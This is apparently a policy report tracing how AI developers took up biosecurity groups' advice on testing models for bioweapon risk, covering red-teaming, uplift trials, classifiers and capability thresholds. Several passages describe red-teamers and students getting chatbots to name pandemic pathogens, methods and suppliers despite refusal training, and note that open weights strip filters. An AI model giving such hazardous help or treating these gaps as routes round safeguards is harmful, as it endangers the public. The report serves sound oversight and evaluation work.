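# How frontier AI developers took up biosecurity organizations' advice on testing and safeguards

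## What was asked for, by whom, and what counts as adoption

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since early 2023, a handful of outside biosecurity organizations, which specialize in preventing the misuse of biology, have advised on how to keep these models from helping someone start an epidemic or build a biological weapon. Their advice covers what to test before a model is released, who should do the testing and what the model should refuse to provide. Some of this advice is now routine in the industry, but developers adopted other parts late, in reduced form or not at all.

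The concern centres on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which explain published science to anyone who asks. In *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (2023), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) warned that without safeguards, a malicious person with little training in biology could use such a model to learn which pathogens might cause catastrophic harm. NTI added that this person would still need money, facilities, materials, and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually learn by doing and seldom write down. How far models lower these barriers was in dispute from the start. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review of the studies published by then, found no sign of an immediate risk from existing models and called for more rigorous methods for studying future ones.

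NTI asked developers to put four existing measures into wide use: evaluations of their models, ways for users to report hazards, technical safeguards that limit harmful outputs, and controls on who can use a model. In *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked for more, and addressed the US government rather than developers. It said the government should not permit the release of a highly capable model until testers have examined it for pandemic risks and the developer has dealt with what they found. Independent third parties with biological expertise would do some of that testing. In mid-2024, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues) added a request for capability thresholds, which are levels of ability set in advance at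 which stronger safeguards become due. Both NTI and the Johns Hopkins center recommended only further study of controls on training data in 2023, so a developer that did nothing about its data that year was not rejecting settled advice.

### Three ways of testing a model and one way of blocking it

A biological capability evaluation is a repeatable test of how well a model performs tasks relevant to causing biological harm. The simplest kind resembles a school exam. A developer might give every new model the same hundred questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, and mark the answers against a key written by virologists. Because the questions and marking stay fixed, the scores can show whether a new model outperforms its predecessor or human experts who took the same exam. They don't measure what a person using the model could accomplish in a laboratory. SecureBio writes several of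 these exams. *2025 in Review*, an account of work there by Mueller and Donoughe (2026), calls it an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk. Pannu and colleagues also pointed out that in 2024 there was no shared view of how much concern a given score should cause.

Expert red-teaming is open-ended probing of a model by specialists who look for dangerous help it might give. For example, a virologist might ask a model what commonly goes wrong when handling a virus she knows well, press it when an answer is vague, and judge whether its help matches that of an experienced colleague. She can find hazards that nobody thought to write a test question about, but her verdict depends on her own judgement, and the work is slow and expensive to repeat. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific did red-teaming for Anthropic in 2023. Its executive chair, Rocco Casagrande (2023), wrote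 in his *Written Statement* to a US Senate forum that red-teaming alone does not determine whether the knowledge a model supplies is enough to enable harm, or whether a search engine or a library would have supplied it just as well.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with existing resources such as the internet. An uplift trial measures this by comparing people who have a model with people who do not. In an early example that Casagrande described, RAND and Gryphon asked teams of similar experience to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had a language model and others had only the internet. If the groups start out alike, the difference between their plans is evidence of what the model contributed.

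When such a trial has few teams on each side, ordinary variation between teams can hide a real effect, so a result of "no significant difference" does not mean that the model made no difference. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) reviewed RAND's experiment and one other, and argued for a similar reason that readers should not treat either as conclusive. A paper exercise also leaves out laboratory work, where tacit knowledge counts most. Finally, the result applies only to the model that the participants used, and Pannu and colleagues warned against reading trials of mid-2023 models as forecasts about later ones.

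A misuse classifier is a safeguard rather than a test. It is a separate automated filter that reads the user's prompt or the model's answer and blocks or flags hazardous ones. It would let through a student's question about how vaccines produce immunity but block a request for ways to make a pathogen spread more easily, even if the model itself would have answered. Developers can measure how often the filter catches requests they already know to be dangerous, but not how well it would handle requests nobody anticipated. A strict filter will also block some legitimate researchers. The filter protects only a model that its developer controls. If a company releases a model with open weights, meaning it publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run the model without the filter. NTI made the general point in 2023 that technical safeguards succeed only if developers control access.

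### The advisers and who pays them

Six organizations account for most of the advice. Two of them, Gryphon Scientific and SecureBio, have sold their services to developers.

Gryphon Scientific was a US consultancy that had spent about two decades advising governments and companies on the risks of new technologies, mainly in biosafety and biosecurity. It listed "leading LLM developers", the US government and the government of another G7 country as clients for its work on language-model misuse. In April 2024, Deloitte announced that it had bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets (Deloitte, 2024), and Gryphon's specialists joined Deloitte's US government and public services business.

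SecureBio is a non-profit that builds biological evaluations, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and assesses models before release. It licenses tests to several developers. For some assessments it asks the company to cover its costs, and for others it accepts no money. It rules out any payment that depends on the result. It has also received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, according to the *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. The largest sum came from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave $17.2 million to SecureBio's other arm, which looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio says that the grant can fund only detection work and that the team evaluating AI models has separate leadership and budgets. Under those terms the evaluators don't receive the money, but their parent organization still benefits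 from a donor tied to a company whose models it assesses.

RAND, a non-profit think tank in California, does policy research and runs its own experiments. According to RAND's *How We're Funded*, governments, universities and other non-profits sponsor most of its work. AI developers are not among those main categories, although one could be among its more than 380 funders. A $14 million gift, recommended by Open Philanthropy and assigned to biosecurity by RAND's president, funds part of its research in that area.

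NTI | bio is the biological programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit that works against nuclear and biological catastrophe. It took money from a developer only recently. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, named NTI among the 14 organizations that shared $1 million from an OpenAI grant competition in August 2026. Scientific American could not establish NTI's share (*OpenAI funds research*). NTI had published its main advice to developers almost three years earlier.

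The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is a university research centre in Baltimore. Government, foundations and gifts support it, according to its *Who We Are* page. Most of the policy documents it lists under *AIxBio*, its heading for artificial intelligence and biotechnology, are replies to US government bodies, so its advice would often reach a company through a regulator, if at all. The same is true of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks from AI and biology. It directs its recommendations on specialised biological design software to a UK ministry, the government's AI testers and the national research funder.

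Those government testers are a separate group. The UK government created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI argues that an evaluator without conflicts of interest brings legitimacy that a company's own tests lack, but it accepts that evaluations cannot give confident assurance that a system is safe. Governments also buy from the advisers. SecureBio won a contract to build biological tests for the European Commission after an earlier award from CAISI. METR, which also recurs in developers' reports, is a general AI evaluator and does not specialize in biology. It measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own.

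A ban on payment by results does not remove every financial pressure on assessors. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argued that many assessors are small enough to become dependent on the companies whose products they test. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors, and some decline it. Those who accept can still worry that an unwelcome finding will lose them the next contract, even if they are paid in full for the current one.

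### What counts as adoption

A developer may test its models for biological risk without having taken anyone's advice. Showing that it took advice requires a dated statement of the advice, a later date for the practice, and a documented link between them. The link can be a contract, a named test, or a credit in a system card, the report in which a developer sets out a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI, for example, provides a clear link when it names SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test among the outside evaluations that supplement its own.

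Some claims of adoption fail because the practice predates the advice. In October 2023, NTI urged developers to adopt safeguards against harmful outputs, but it noted in the same report that many were already training models to refuse certain topics. Refusal training therefore cannot count as adoption of NTI's advice.

Links that only the adviser asserts deserve more caution. Mueller and Donoughe report that all the frontier developers have cited SecureBio's evaluations in model cards or risk frameworks, which anyone can check in the published documents. They also report that SecureBio's lists of dangerous topics were used to filter training data for several frontier models. Readers have only SecureBio's word for this second claim, because Mueller and Donoughe don't name the models or the developers.

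This report sorts outcomes into four grades. Advice counts as adopted when a developer's practice matches it in substance, and as adopted in part when the practice leaves out a feature the advisers asked for. For example, the Johns Hopkins center wanted outside testing to be a condition of release, whereas the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes it as a complement to a company's internal assessments, for use "where appropriate". A developer that has outsiders test only some of its models has adopted the center's advice in part.

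Advice counts as "declined" only if the developer refused it on the record, as OpenAI did when it published its reasons for not following some outside recommendations about gpt-oss, its open-weights release of August 2025. Everything else is "not known", a category that was large early on. When Pannu and colleagues surveyed twelve developers in March 2024, six, including xAI, had published nothing about how they assessed biological risk. Publishing nothing is weak evidence that a company did nothing, because a consultation can leave no public trace. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published treat the terms of the agreement as confidential and require assessors to get approval before they publish research based on the work.

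### Other ways to explain the same record

Even a well-documented link between advice and a developer's actions doesn't show what caused the developer to act, since the developer may have commissioned the advice. Casagrande told the Senate forum that Anthropic had approached Gryphon. Gryphon's experts then shaped how the testing was done, but Anthropic already wanted to test. A commission is therefore good evidence that an adviser influenced a developer's methods, but not that it persuaded the developer to begin testing.

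Governments were pressing for similar things at the same time. In October 2023 a White House executive order told US agencies to develop evaluations of hazardous AI capabilities, including biological ones. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that advises on technology policy, has argued that companies' self-assessments are unlikely to be sufficient. The influence of governments is hard to separate from that of biosecurity organizations because the people overlapped. In November 2023 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gathered 51 participants in Washington, where staff from six AI companies talked with White House officials and experts from RAND, Gryphon and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. One of the RAND participants, Greg McKelvey, appears in NTI's report from the previous month as a White House biosecurity official. An organization's influence is easier to identify when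 a developer uses something specific to it, such as its question set, than when the developer makes a general commitment to test for biological risk, which could be a response to anyone's request.

Finally, a developer's own staff may have had the idea independently, or even first. The contributors to NTI's 2023 report included employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some of its recommendations may describe what companies were already planning. Outside researchers also joined developers. Anjali Gopal attended the Johns Hopkins meeting as a researcher from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and NTI later listed her as a signatory affiliated with Anthropic. After such a move, a specialist's ideas can enter the developer's practice without any contract or credit, and they will look like the developer's own in the published record.

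## 2023: the first red-teaming contracts and the public calls for testing

### August 2022 to March 2023: outside experts test GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, when the model finished training. That was ten months before researchers at MIT and SecureBio publicly called for outside testing of new models for biological risk. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, more than 50 experts took part, from fields including biorisk, chemistry, nuclear risks, cybersecurity, law and education. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) traces the company's external red-teaming back to the launch of DALL-E 2, an image generator, earlier in 2022.

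The weapons testing covered nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats. Experts probed an early version of GPT-4 with few safeguards, and later versions, for information that would help someone develop or acquire such weapons. They also researched a set of questions using both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without reducing accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the model alone would not enable anyone to build a weapon, but that it made obscure public information quicker to find and easier to follow, especially for people without scientific training. The experts also found that GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use or contained errors, and that longer answers were more likely to be wrong.

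The comparison with search engines resembled an uplift trial, but it is weak evidence. OpenAI did not report how many questions the experts used, who did the searching or how much the times varied. It also pooled four kinds of weapon, so readers cannot tell how much of the result applies to biology. Gaulkin (2023) noted in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* that nobody had rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with that of other methods. One tester he interviewed, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about ten hours with the model, mostly using a version without safety training. She found its detailed, procedural answers "a little bit novel" but not alarming.

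Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, reported that each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on the model and that most of those who spoke to the Financial Times earned about $100 an hour. None of the 14 interviewees she listed came from Gryphon, SecureBio, RAND or the other biosecurity organizations. OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding testers probably favoured risks already prominent among academics and AI companies. OpenAI was therefore using outside experts to look for biological hazards well before the public advice, but it is not known whether any biosecurity organization was involved.

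For biology, OpenAI relied on the experts' judgement. The automated evaluations it described covered categories such as hate speech, self-harm and illicit advice, and it reported no fixed set of biology questions that it could reuse on its next model. It did publish the experts' findings. John Burden, a Cambridge researcher who studies how to evaluate AI, told Gaulkin that he had not previously seen a developer discuss such risks in an actual system at this length. He also warned that companies testing their own products come under pressure to "shove things under the rug".

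### February 2023: Anthropic hires Gryphon

Gryphon started working with language-model developers in February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release. In December, Casagrande told the Senate forum that Anthropic had approached Gryphon to red-team its models. Gryphon assigned virologists and microbiologists with long experience in biosecurity to the work. They wrote a rubric of several dozen questions that covered a biological attack from start to finish, each about a piece of knowledge an attacker might lack.

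A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so Gryphon asked every question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented facts, but they answered almost all the questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. A Gryphon staff member who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studied a pandemic-capable virus judged that the models could help with common problems in that work at the level of a postdoctoral researcher.

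Answering correctly "at least sometimes" is a weak standard, because a model with a one-in-five chance of answering correctly has an 89% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). A novice who asked only once would still have an 80% chance of getting a wrong answer, and one who asked ten times would have to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones. The critical questions that the models got right nearly every time are therefore more worrying, but Casagrande did not say how many there were.

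Gryphon also tested whether the models were improving. It worked with developers to test versions that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier, and ran more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. A model that is right 20% of the time could easily give anywhere from zero to four correct answers in ten runs, whereas thousands of runs narrow the uncertainty to a percentage point or two. The earlier versions did significantly worse, and Casagrande inferred that the next generation would make fewer mistakes. He wrote that his team would probably have judged the risk to be low if it had done the study a year earlier, and might have found models that could truly aid misuse if it had done the study a year later.

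That forecast extends a trend of only about a year. Casagrande published neither the questions nor the scores, so outsiders cannot check how steep the trend was. Still, the method was closer to a biological capability evaluation than anything OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. By December, Gryphon was building similar evaluations with several developers that Casagrande did not name.

Anthropic then asked Gryphon to work out which kinds of misuse mattered most. Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts, who discussed dangerous scenarios and the gaps in knowledge that currently prevent them. The resulting list went beyond weapons to include damage to ecosystems and to the biotechnology economy, break-ins at laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, and the recovery of details that editors had removed from sensitive papers. Casagrande said the list was meant to let Anthropic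 train its models not to help with such things. If Anthropic used it that way, outside specialists helped decide what a commercial model would refuse, a more specific influence than any general call for testing. However, only Gryphon's account is on record, and Anthropic did not mention the workshops when it described the red-teaming that July.

### June 2023: an hour in an MIT classroom

While Gryphon's first results were still private, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) publicly reported a demonstration from an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Two of the paper's five authors, including the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, listed SecureBio among their affiliations. Participants without scientific training, in three groups of three or four, had one hour to find out whether chatbots, including GPT-4, would help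 a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within that hour, the chatbots named four potential pandemic pathogens and pointed to published methods and possible suppliers, refusing only occasionally.

The authors called this a "qualitative classroom exercise" and did not present it as a rigorous experiment. It had no pre-registered plan, no repeated prompts and no detailed records. The only replication was that three groups worked independently. The students had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, so they probably knew better than most people what to ask. There was no comparison group without chatbots. Students could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is impossible to say how much the chatbots added. Nobody attempted any laboratory work.

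Soice and colleagues accepted that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert to a pandemic. They thought that three of the four pathogens would probably not cause one even if released, and that the fourth certainly would but could not be made by non-scientists. They attributed the chatbots' failure more to gaps in public knowledge about pathogens than to any limit of the chatbots. Their main conclusion was that language models will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as someone credibly identifies them. An hour of questions and answers cannot support a prediction that broad. The exercise is better evidence for the narrower point that the refusal training of the time did not reliably stop laypeople from getting hazardous information, since a few successes are enough to show that a safeguard can fail.

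On this basis, the authors asked for much more than OpenAI and Anthropic had described. They wrote that, at a minimum, third parties skilled in assessing catastrophic biological risks should evaluate every new model larger than GPT-3 before its public release. GPT-3 was then three years old, so the rule would have covered many models that were far from the frontier. OpenAI had picked its own testers for GPT-4, and Anthropic had hired Gryphon voluntarily. The proposal would have made outside evaluation routine for any developer with a sufficiently large model. The authors also wanted developers to remove hazardous publications from training data, and they called for screening of all synthetic DNA orders. Two of the authors belonged to SecureBio, which stood to gain work from the proposal and later did such evaluations for developers.

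### July 2023: Anthropic's account and the White House commitments

On July 21, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) committed them to internal and external red-teaming for misuse and for national security concerns "such as bio, cyber". Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate panel that his company had spent six months studying the misuse of biology with biosecurity experts, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Anthropic published its own account of that work the next day.

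Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reported more than 150 hours of work with unnamed "top biosecurity experts". Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) identified them as Gryphon's. The experts used a secure connection to the model without the monitoring that applied to ordinary customers. Anthropic recommended that anyone repeating the exercise in another field plan for at least 100 hours. Kahn spent far less time with GPT-4, ten hours, although OpenAI's 50 or so experts must together have spent at least 500 hours across all subjects. It is not known how much of that time they spent on biology.

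The results broadly matched Casagrande's later description. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, rarely in most areas but more often in others. Larger models appeared more capable. Anthropic concluded that, without safeguards, language models could help a malicious person work faster than with the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small in mid-2023 but growing fast, and that the risk could become real within two or three years.

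Expert red-teaming could support the first of these findings, but supporting the claim about speed required an uplift trial. Anthropic reported no such trial but listed one among the experiments it wanted to run repeatedly. In December Casagrande said nobody had yet done one large enough to settle the matter. RAND was working on a small one, a planning exercise with models from the summer of 2023, and published the results the following year (RAND, 2024).

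Anthropic had also begun to act on its findings. By July, three months before NTI's report, it had added two safeguards to its public model. It had changed how it trained the model so that it could better distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology, and had added classifier-based filters to make dangerous chains of information harder to obtain. Anthropic said the red-teaming had revealed these measures, so Gryphon's experts may have contributed to them, but it did not say who proposed them. It published no figures on how well the filters worked.

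In the post, Anthropic called for new, impartial third parties, which it offered to support, to carry out national security evaluations as intermediaries between companies and governments. Soice and colleagues had publicly asked for outside evaluators less than two months earlier. Unlike them, Anthropic did not say that a model should stay unreleased until the evaluators had examined it.

OpenAI and Anthropic began this work before the White House commitments, so the commitments cannot be the reason either company started. OpenAI had begun recruiting experts eleven months earlier, and Gryphon had been at work for five months. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's commentary, noted that many AI companies already did red-teaming. Anthropic said that it had advocated for the commitments as well as joining them, so in its case at least, some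 of the influence ran from the company to the government.

The other five signatories, Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft, may be different. No comparable account shows them working with biosecurity experts on their language models before July 2023, although Gryphon had clients it did not name. A public promise to the White House could have prompted biological testing at any of them. It would also have created demand for experts like Gryphon's. A comment published by the think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that red-teaming such risks effectively would take very broad expertise.

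The companies' commitments were much narrower than the MIT proposal. They applied only to models more powerful overall than the existing frontier, which the White House text illustrated with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. This exempted every model already on the market and any new one that only matched them. Independent experts were to do the testing only "in part", and the commitments set out no penalty for companies that broke them. There is no documented link between the commitments and the MIT paper published the month before.

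### October 2023: NTI's report and the executive order

NTI published its recommendations in October, after interviews with more than 30 experts. It called for wider use of existing safeguards and proposed an international "AI-Bio Forum", where developers and biosecurity experts would agree on best practice and share resources. The forum was the newer request for companies that had already begun testing, because it would have let others use methods developed under private arrangements like Anthropic's contract with Gryphon.

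Of the 27 participants whom NTI listed by name, four worked for developers: Logan Graham at Anthropic, Sarah Shoker at OpenAI, and Rob Fergus and Antonia Paterson at Google DeepMind. Gaulkin had reported in March that OpenAI credited Shoker with the non-proliferation and national security red-teaming of GPT-4, so she had worked on a developer's weapons testing before helping to inform a report that urged developers to test. Colleagues at Google DeepMind and Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon also reviewed the text, and NTI thanked them for particularly thoughtful comments.

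The same list included Casagrande, Esvelt and two people from RAND. Gryphon, too, may have told NTI what had already worked for a client. Advice gathered this way would closely resemble existing practice, but it could still be right. A developer that had done no testing probably found measures already in use elsewhere easier to accept than untried ones.

NTI acknowledged that the biosecurity experts disagreed about how serious the risk was and which tools posed the most. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, another NTI participant, told Semafor that nobody could predict how a newly released pathogen would behave in human populations. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, argued that a model could not replace tacit knowledge. Semafor's reporter found that AI researchers who worried about bioweapons rarely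 mentioned these objections. The objections weaken the case for alarm more than the case for testing, because measuring how much a model helps is one way to find out whether the sceptics are right.

At the end of the month, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the order's sections on capability assessments, reporting requirements and the security of federal data referred to models that could help people develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The order went further than the July commitments by calling on developers to share test results with the government. The Edge Singapore reported that it also directed the Department of Energy to ensure that AI systems posed no chemical, biological or nuclear risk. The publication also reported that OpenAI formed a "preparedness" team for such risks in the same month,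 though the timing does not show that one led to the other.

Government testing policy also borrowed from the companies. The order told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for red-teaming. Ahmad and colleagues say that methods developed at laboratories like OpenAI partly informed this work. They are OpenAI employees describing their own company's influence, but the timing supports their claim, because OpenAI had published its red-teaming of GPT-4 seven months before the order.

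President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that his administration also cut the specialized White House biodefence staff, and that at times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity. The order could have encouraged developers to build testing programmes while it was in force, but it could not have required them to continue those programmes after it was revoked.

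### Who led whom

Some of the biosecurity experts took their concerns to the White House. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* reports that in 2023 Esvelt used ChatGPT to help plan a dangerous pathogen and put the unassembled ingredients in a box of test tubes, which a colleague carried into a White House meeting on biological risks. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes Casagrande bringing a very similar box to a briefing for White House officials, almost certainly on the same occasion. Neither account gives the month, so the demonstration may have helped to shape the October order or may have come after it. Gryphon was meanwhile seeking government work. In its slides for a US intelligence research agency, *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk*, it offered its experience with both government bodies and corporations.

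Dance reports that Esvelt has also advised Anthropic and OpenAI, but does not say when. A recommendation from him could therefore have reached a developer through its own consultant, a published paper or a government official, and the public record would not show which. Dates are a more reliable guide, so the table lists the year's main requests beside the closest known action by developers.

| Request | Who made it, and when | Nearest developer practice |
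|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of models for biological misuse, for example by red-teaming | NTI, October 2023 | OpenAI from August 2022; Anthropic from February 2023 |
| Safeguards that limit harmful answers | NTI, October 2023 | OpenAI by March 2023; Anthropic by July 2023 |
| Third-party evaluation of every new model larger than GPT-3 | Soice and colleagues, June 2023 | Pledge by seven companies in July 2023, only for models beyond the existing frontier |
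| Repeated experiments comparing models with search engines | Anthropic, July 2023 | OpenAI's comparison for GPT-4, on a scale it did not report |

OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun testing before the public advice of 2023 appeared, so that advice did not prompt them to start. Biosecurity organizations could have advised them privately before they began, but in the only approach on record, a developer approached a biosecurity organization. NTI's call for evaluations and output safeguards cannot count as advice that these two companies adopted that year, although it may have reached developers that had not yet begun testing.

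Biosecurity specialists had more influence over how the testing was done than over whether to test or what to do with the results. Anthropic decided it wanted red-teaming, but Gryphon wrote the questions, chose how often to repeat them and assembled the experts who ranked the dangers. Anthropic selected the evaluator, decided how much to publish and remained free to release the model whatever Gryphon found. The MIT proposal would have removed some of that discretion by making third-party evaluation a condition of public access, but none of the seven companies accepted that condition in its July pledge.

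## September 2023 to 2024: written thresholds and the first controlled trials

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay a release whenever a model's abilities exceeded what the available safeguards could handle. OpenAI published a similar policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in December, and Google DeepMind followed with its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. Before these policies, developers commissioned red-teaming when they chose to. The three developers had now committed to keep testing their models and had described in advance the results that would call for stronger safeguards.

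### The thresholds and what they triggered

Anthropic modelled its scheme on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). An ASL-2 model might give hazardous information that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be of much use. A model counted as ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

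At ASL-3, Anthropic would have to protect the model's parameters against theft by criminals and terrorists, and run classifiers or similar tools to detect misuse. World-class experts would have to probe the model for many dozens of hours per subject, and Anthropic could release it only if the experts failed to get seriously useful help from it. This was stricter than the White House commitments of July, in which seven companies had promised red-teaming without saying what result would stop a release.

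Anthropic planned to test for warning signs every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in technique. It wanted the tests to give warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, so that a model that narrowly passed one test would be tested again before reaching that point. The plan depends on dangerous ability growing predictably with compute, and Anthropic acknowledged fundamental disagreements about which biological abilities matter and how to measure them.

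OpenAI rated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks together on a four-level scale. A "low" model was about as useful as a textbook or search engine. A "medium" model meaningfully helped existing experts create a known threat. A "high" model could give the same help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, or enable an expert to develop a new threat. A "critical" model could help anyone create a known threat, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole process itself with laboratory equipment. OpenAI would release only models whose risk was medium or below after safeguards, and would further develop only those whose risk was high or below after safeguards. It planned to repeat its tests at least every time effective compute doubled.

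Google DeepMind called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and made biosecurity one of four domains. The two biological levels covered significant help for non-experts with known threats and help for experts with new ones. The company set out a range of possible mitigations, whereas OpenAI had a fixed rule about release. Google DeepMind said the risks were "beyond the reach of present-day models", according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*.

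| First version | Biological threshold | What was due when a model reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than with search engines and textbooks | Stronger security, misuse detection, and release only if expert red-teamers fail to get dangerous help |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | "High": anyone with basic training can create a known threat, or an expert a new one | No release until safeguards bring the risk down to "medium" |
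| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Significant help for non-experts with known threats, or for experts with new ones | Measures chosen from a range of security and deployment options |

The three companies could have classified the same model differently. If a model saved trained virologists a great deal of work on a known pathogen but did not help beginners, OpenAI would have rated it medium and could have released it. Under Anthropic's wording, the same model might have reached ASL-3, because the definition depended on the increase in risk and did not specify whom the model had to help.

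Some critics thought the companies' risk thresholds were too high. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policy with government guidance by the think tank IAPS, judged that Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed too much risk and objected that some of them were relative. If a company promises only that its model adds little to existing risk, the promise becomes easier to keep as existing risk grows. Anthropic had already addressed one version of this problem by excluding other companies' language models from its baseline, so that a rival's dangerous release could not make its own model look harmless. The commentary *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* welcomed OpenAI's policy as better than expected but found it vague in several places and its "critical" thresholds too high.

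The companies also kept the final decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate would make it with advice from an internal group, and the board could overrule them. OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its test results, but let the same internal group, OpenAI's leadership or the board decide how often. Soice and colleagues had asked for outside evaluation before every release.

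### Who advised on the policies

Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, the evaluation group later renamed METR, for "substantial advice and collaboration", and said it had worked out its security measures with the researchers behind a forthcoming RAND report on protecting model parameters. Neither contribution concerned biology. For biological risk, Anthropic said only that it would consult "world-class biosecurity experts" through a written report and a series of workshops.

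Those experts were probably Gryphon's. The Gryphon workshops Casagrande described in December closely resemble what Anthropic had planned in September. If they are the same, Gryphon influenced both the questions Anthropic asked its models and which abilities it thought should trigger safeguards.

One of the sample tests in OpenAI's framework was nearly identical to a trial that OpenAI was running with Gryphon, though the framework named no biosecurity adviser. In the sample, biologists would write instructions using either a search engine alone or a search engine and GPT, and graders would compare the results for accuracy, completeness and innovation. Six weeks after releasing the framework, OpenAI published a trial with the same comparison and the same three measures. It used tasks and scoring rubrics that Gryphon had written, and Casagrande was one of the authors.

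By March 2024, Anthropic had replaced the word "substantially" with figures. According to Pannu and colleagues, the Claude 3 system card listed two results that would require the company to consult experts. The first was people without expertise scoring over 25% higher on advanced weapons-related questions with the model than with Google alone. The second was the model scoring 25% higher than its predecessor, Claude 2.1, on one of two question sets.

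The quoted 25% could mean a relative improvement or a gain in percentage points. If the Google group got 40% of answers right, the others would reach 50% on the first reading and 65% on the second. Crossing the threshold also had a mild consequence, since it led to a discussion with experts and not directly to ASL-3 safeguards. Still, outsiders could at least ask whether Anthropic had crossed it. Of the twelve developers surveyed, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their thresholds. Microsoft said it had thresholds but kept them private.

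Google DeepMind had reported asking its models 50 adversarial questions in each of three fields (biological, radiological and nuclear), with specialists judging the answers. The section on dangerous capabilities later disappeared from the company's paper, but Pannu and colleagues kept a copy of the original.

### RAND's attack-planning study

Testing a model against a threshold defined by how much it adds to existing resources calls for an uplift trial, and RAND's study with Gryphon was the first sizeable one. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the sceptical 2024 review, reports 45 participants with varying experience of biology and language models. They worked in teams of three, and each person had up to 80 hours over seven weeks to write a plan for an attack. RAND randomly chose which teams could use a language model as well as the internet.

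Casagrande gave the first news of the results to the Senate forum in December 2023. He said that teams with a model had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than teams without one, but that the scientific side of their plans was not significantly different. He called this preliminary because there were few teams. He suggested that the models' errors might have held back the scientific planning, or that participants new to chatbots might have used them badly.

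The final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), published in January 2024, found no measurable change in risk from the models then available. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, judges scored each plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale, and plans made with a model averaged 0.22 points lower than those made with the internet alone. It reports that plans made with one of the two models averaged 0.12 points higher than the internet-only plans, while plans made with the other averaged 0.56 points lower.

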